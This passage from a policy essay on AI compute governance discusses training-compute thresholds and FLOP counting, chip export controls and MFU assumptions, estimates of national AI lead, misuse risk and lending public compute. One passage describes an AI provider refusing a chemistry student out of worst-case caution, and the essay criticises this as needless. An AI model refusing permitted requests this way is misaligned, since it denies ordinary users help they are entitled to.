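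The revoked American order also had a rule based on possession. It applied to cloud companies that had clusters with fast enough networking and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, whether or not anyone was using them. That capacity equals roughly 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit rating.

A rule about training has to be based on the compute used to train a particular model, so idle chips don't count. A developer with a low MFU reaches the threshold at the same number of FLOP as an efficient one, but takes longer. Chip counts are still useful for deciding whom to ask about their training runs. At an MFU of 40%, 1,000 H100s would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, and 100 would take eight years. B could do it in under two days with its whole fleet.

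When training compute is close to the threshold, the counting method can determine which side it falls on. *MAI-1* lists three stages of training for Microsoft's MAI-Base-1, which together took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. That rule leaves out attention arithmetic. If the model uses ordinary attention and every training text was of the maximum length, counting half of that arithmetic raises the total to 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and counting all of it raises the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵.

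The threshold also becomes outdated as better methods let developers build capable models below it and growing budgets push more ordinary models above it. Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP, which the Act allows but doesn't require. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, this tenfold increase would offset only about 20 months of growth, and the higher threshold would still miss capable models that need less compute.

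Neither threshold covers inference. Ansari argues in a September review that an ability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design might need only 10²⁴ in another that uses more compute at inference. Developers can also stay under a threshold by adapting or combining existing models.

These weaknesses are serious if a regulator uses the threshold alone to decide which models are dangerous. They matter less if the regulator uses it only to choose which models to examine, because the regulator can then exempt harmless models after testing them. But testing can't catch a dangerous model that falls below the threshold and never reaches the regulator.

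### Export controls

For export decisions, it is safer to assume that the buyer will reach a good but realistic MFU, because a government can't take the chips back if the buyer's engineers get better at using them. In May 2025 the United States announced a deal that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If officials assumed an MFU of 11% and the users later reached 40%, a year's shipment would do more than three and a half times as much work as expected.

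The effect of refusing to sell chips to a rival depends on how well it already uses the ones it has. Suppose controls leave a developer with 200,000 chips instead of 400,000. If its MFU is 15%, it can make up the loss by reaching 30%. If its MFU is already 40%, it would need 80%, which no large training run comes near. Controls therefore hurt efficient developers most in the short term, which fits Liang's complaint. They may mainly lead inefficient developers to hire better engineers.

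US controls restrict chips based on their performance. Ansari points out that the controls also depend on knowing who ends up with a chip, spotting sales through third countries, and stopping buyers from renting the same compute or combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves don't provide any of these abilities. An estimate of the controls' effect should therefore include smuggled and rented compute as well as legal purchases.

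Restricting exports too much also has drawbacks. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped compute exports to most countries, and its successor rescinded the caps. Egan warns that broad restrictions may alienate allies and encourage them to look for other suppliers. She would keep the most advanced compute in the United States and its closest allies and supply less capable compute to partners elsewhere. Officials would then have to judge how much compute a partner needs for ordinary use and how much it could put into a frontier training run.

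### National lead, misuse and public compute

Estimates of which country leads in AI usually combine several questions with different answers. One country may have the best model while another serves more users or, as Ding argues, spreads the technology through more of its economy. A single index would hide those differences. An analyst could instead report present performance beside a near-term estimate, stating the repairs and deadline it assumes. A's figure would be 44,000 today and perhaps 80,000 if it reaches an MFU of 20% within six months, against 72,000 for B in both cases.

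A country's total chip count overstates the computing power it could use in a single training run if the chips are spread over many small sites, as some of China's are. The total is more informative for work that small sites can do separately, such as serving a model that fits on one server. A government that misjudges its lead may neglect its weaknesses if its estimate is too high, or rush out models without enough testing if it is too low.

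Misuse rarely requires a large fleet of chips. One server with eight H20s can run DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to find every computer running a copy of a model. They also warn that some specialised models could be dangerous despite taking little compute to train. A regulator should therefore measure what a skilled person can do with the model, the right tools and plenty of time. An average user's results would understate the risk, because one successful attack can do great harm.

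Assuming the worst about every user could also lead a provider to refuse a chemistry student because an expert might misuse the same answer. The regulator can reduce such refusals by measuring uplift separately for different kinds of user and restricting only the help that greatly increases a user's ability to carry out a dangerous task.

An agency that lends public compute should compare the extra work each loan makes possible, not the applicants' average efficiency. Suppose it has 1,000 chips to lend, and the applicants are a company with 100,000 chips and a university team with none. The company may have twice the team's MFU, but the loan would increase its stock by only 1%, while the team could run an experiment that was impossible before.

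A government could lend chips for three months, check which planned jobs finished and whether anyone used the results, and then decide whether to renew. If it chose badly, it would lose a few months of chip time. Building a data centre before finding out who can use it risks much more, because the government will still own the building when the chips are out of date.
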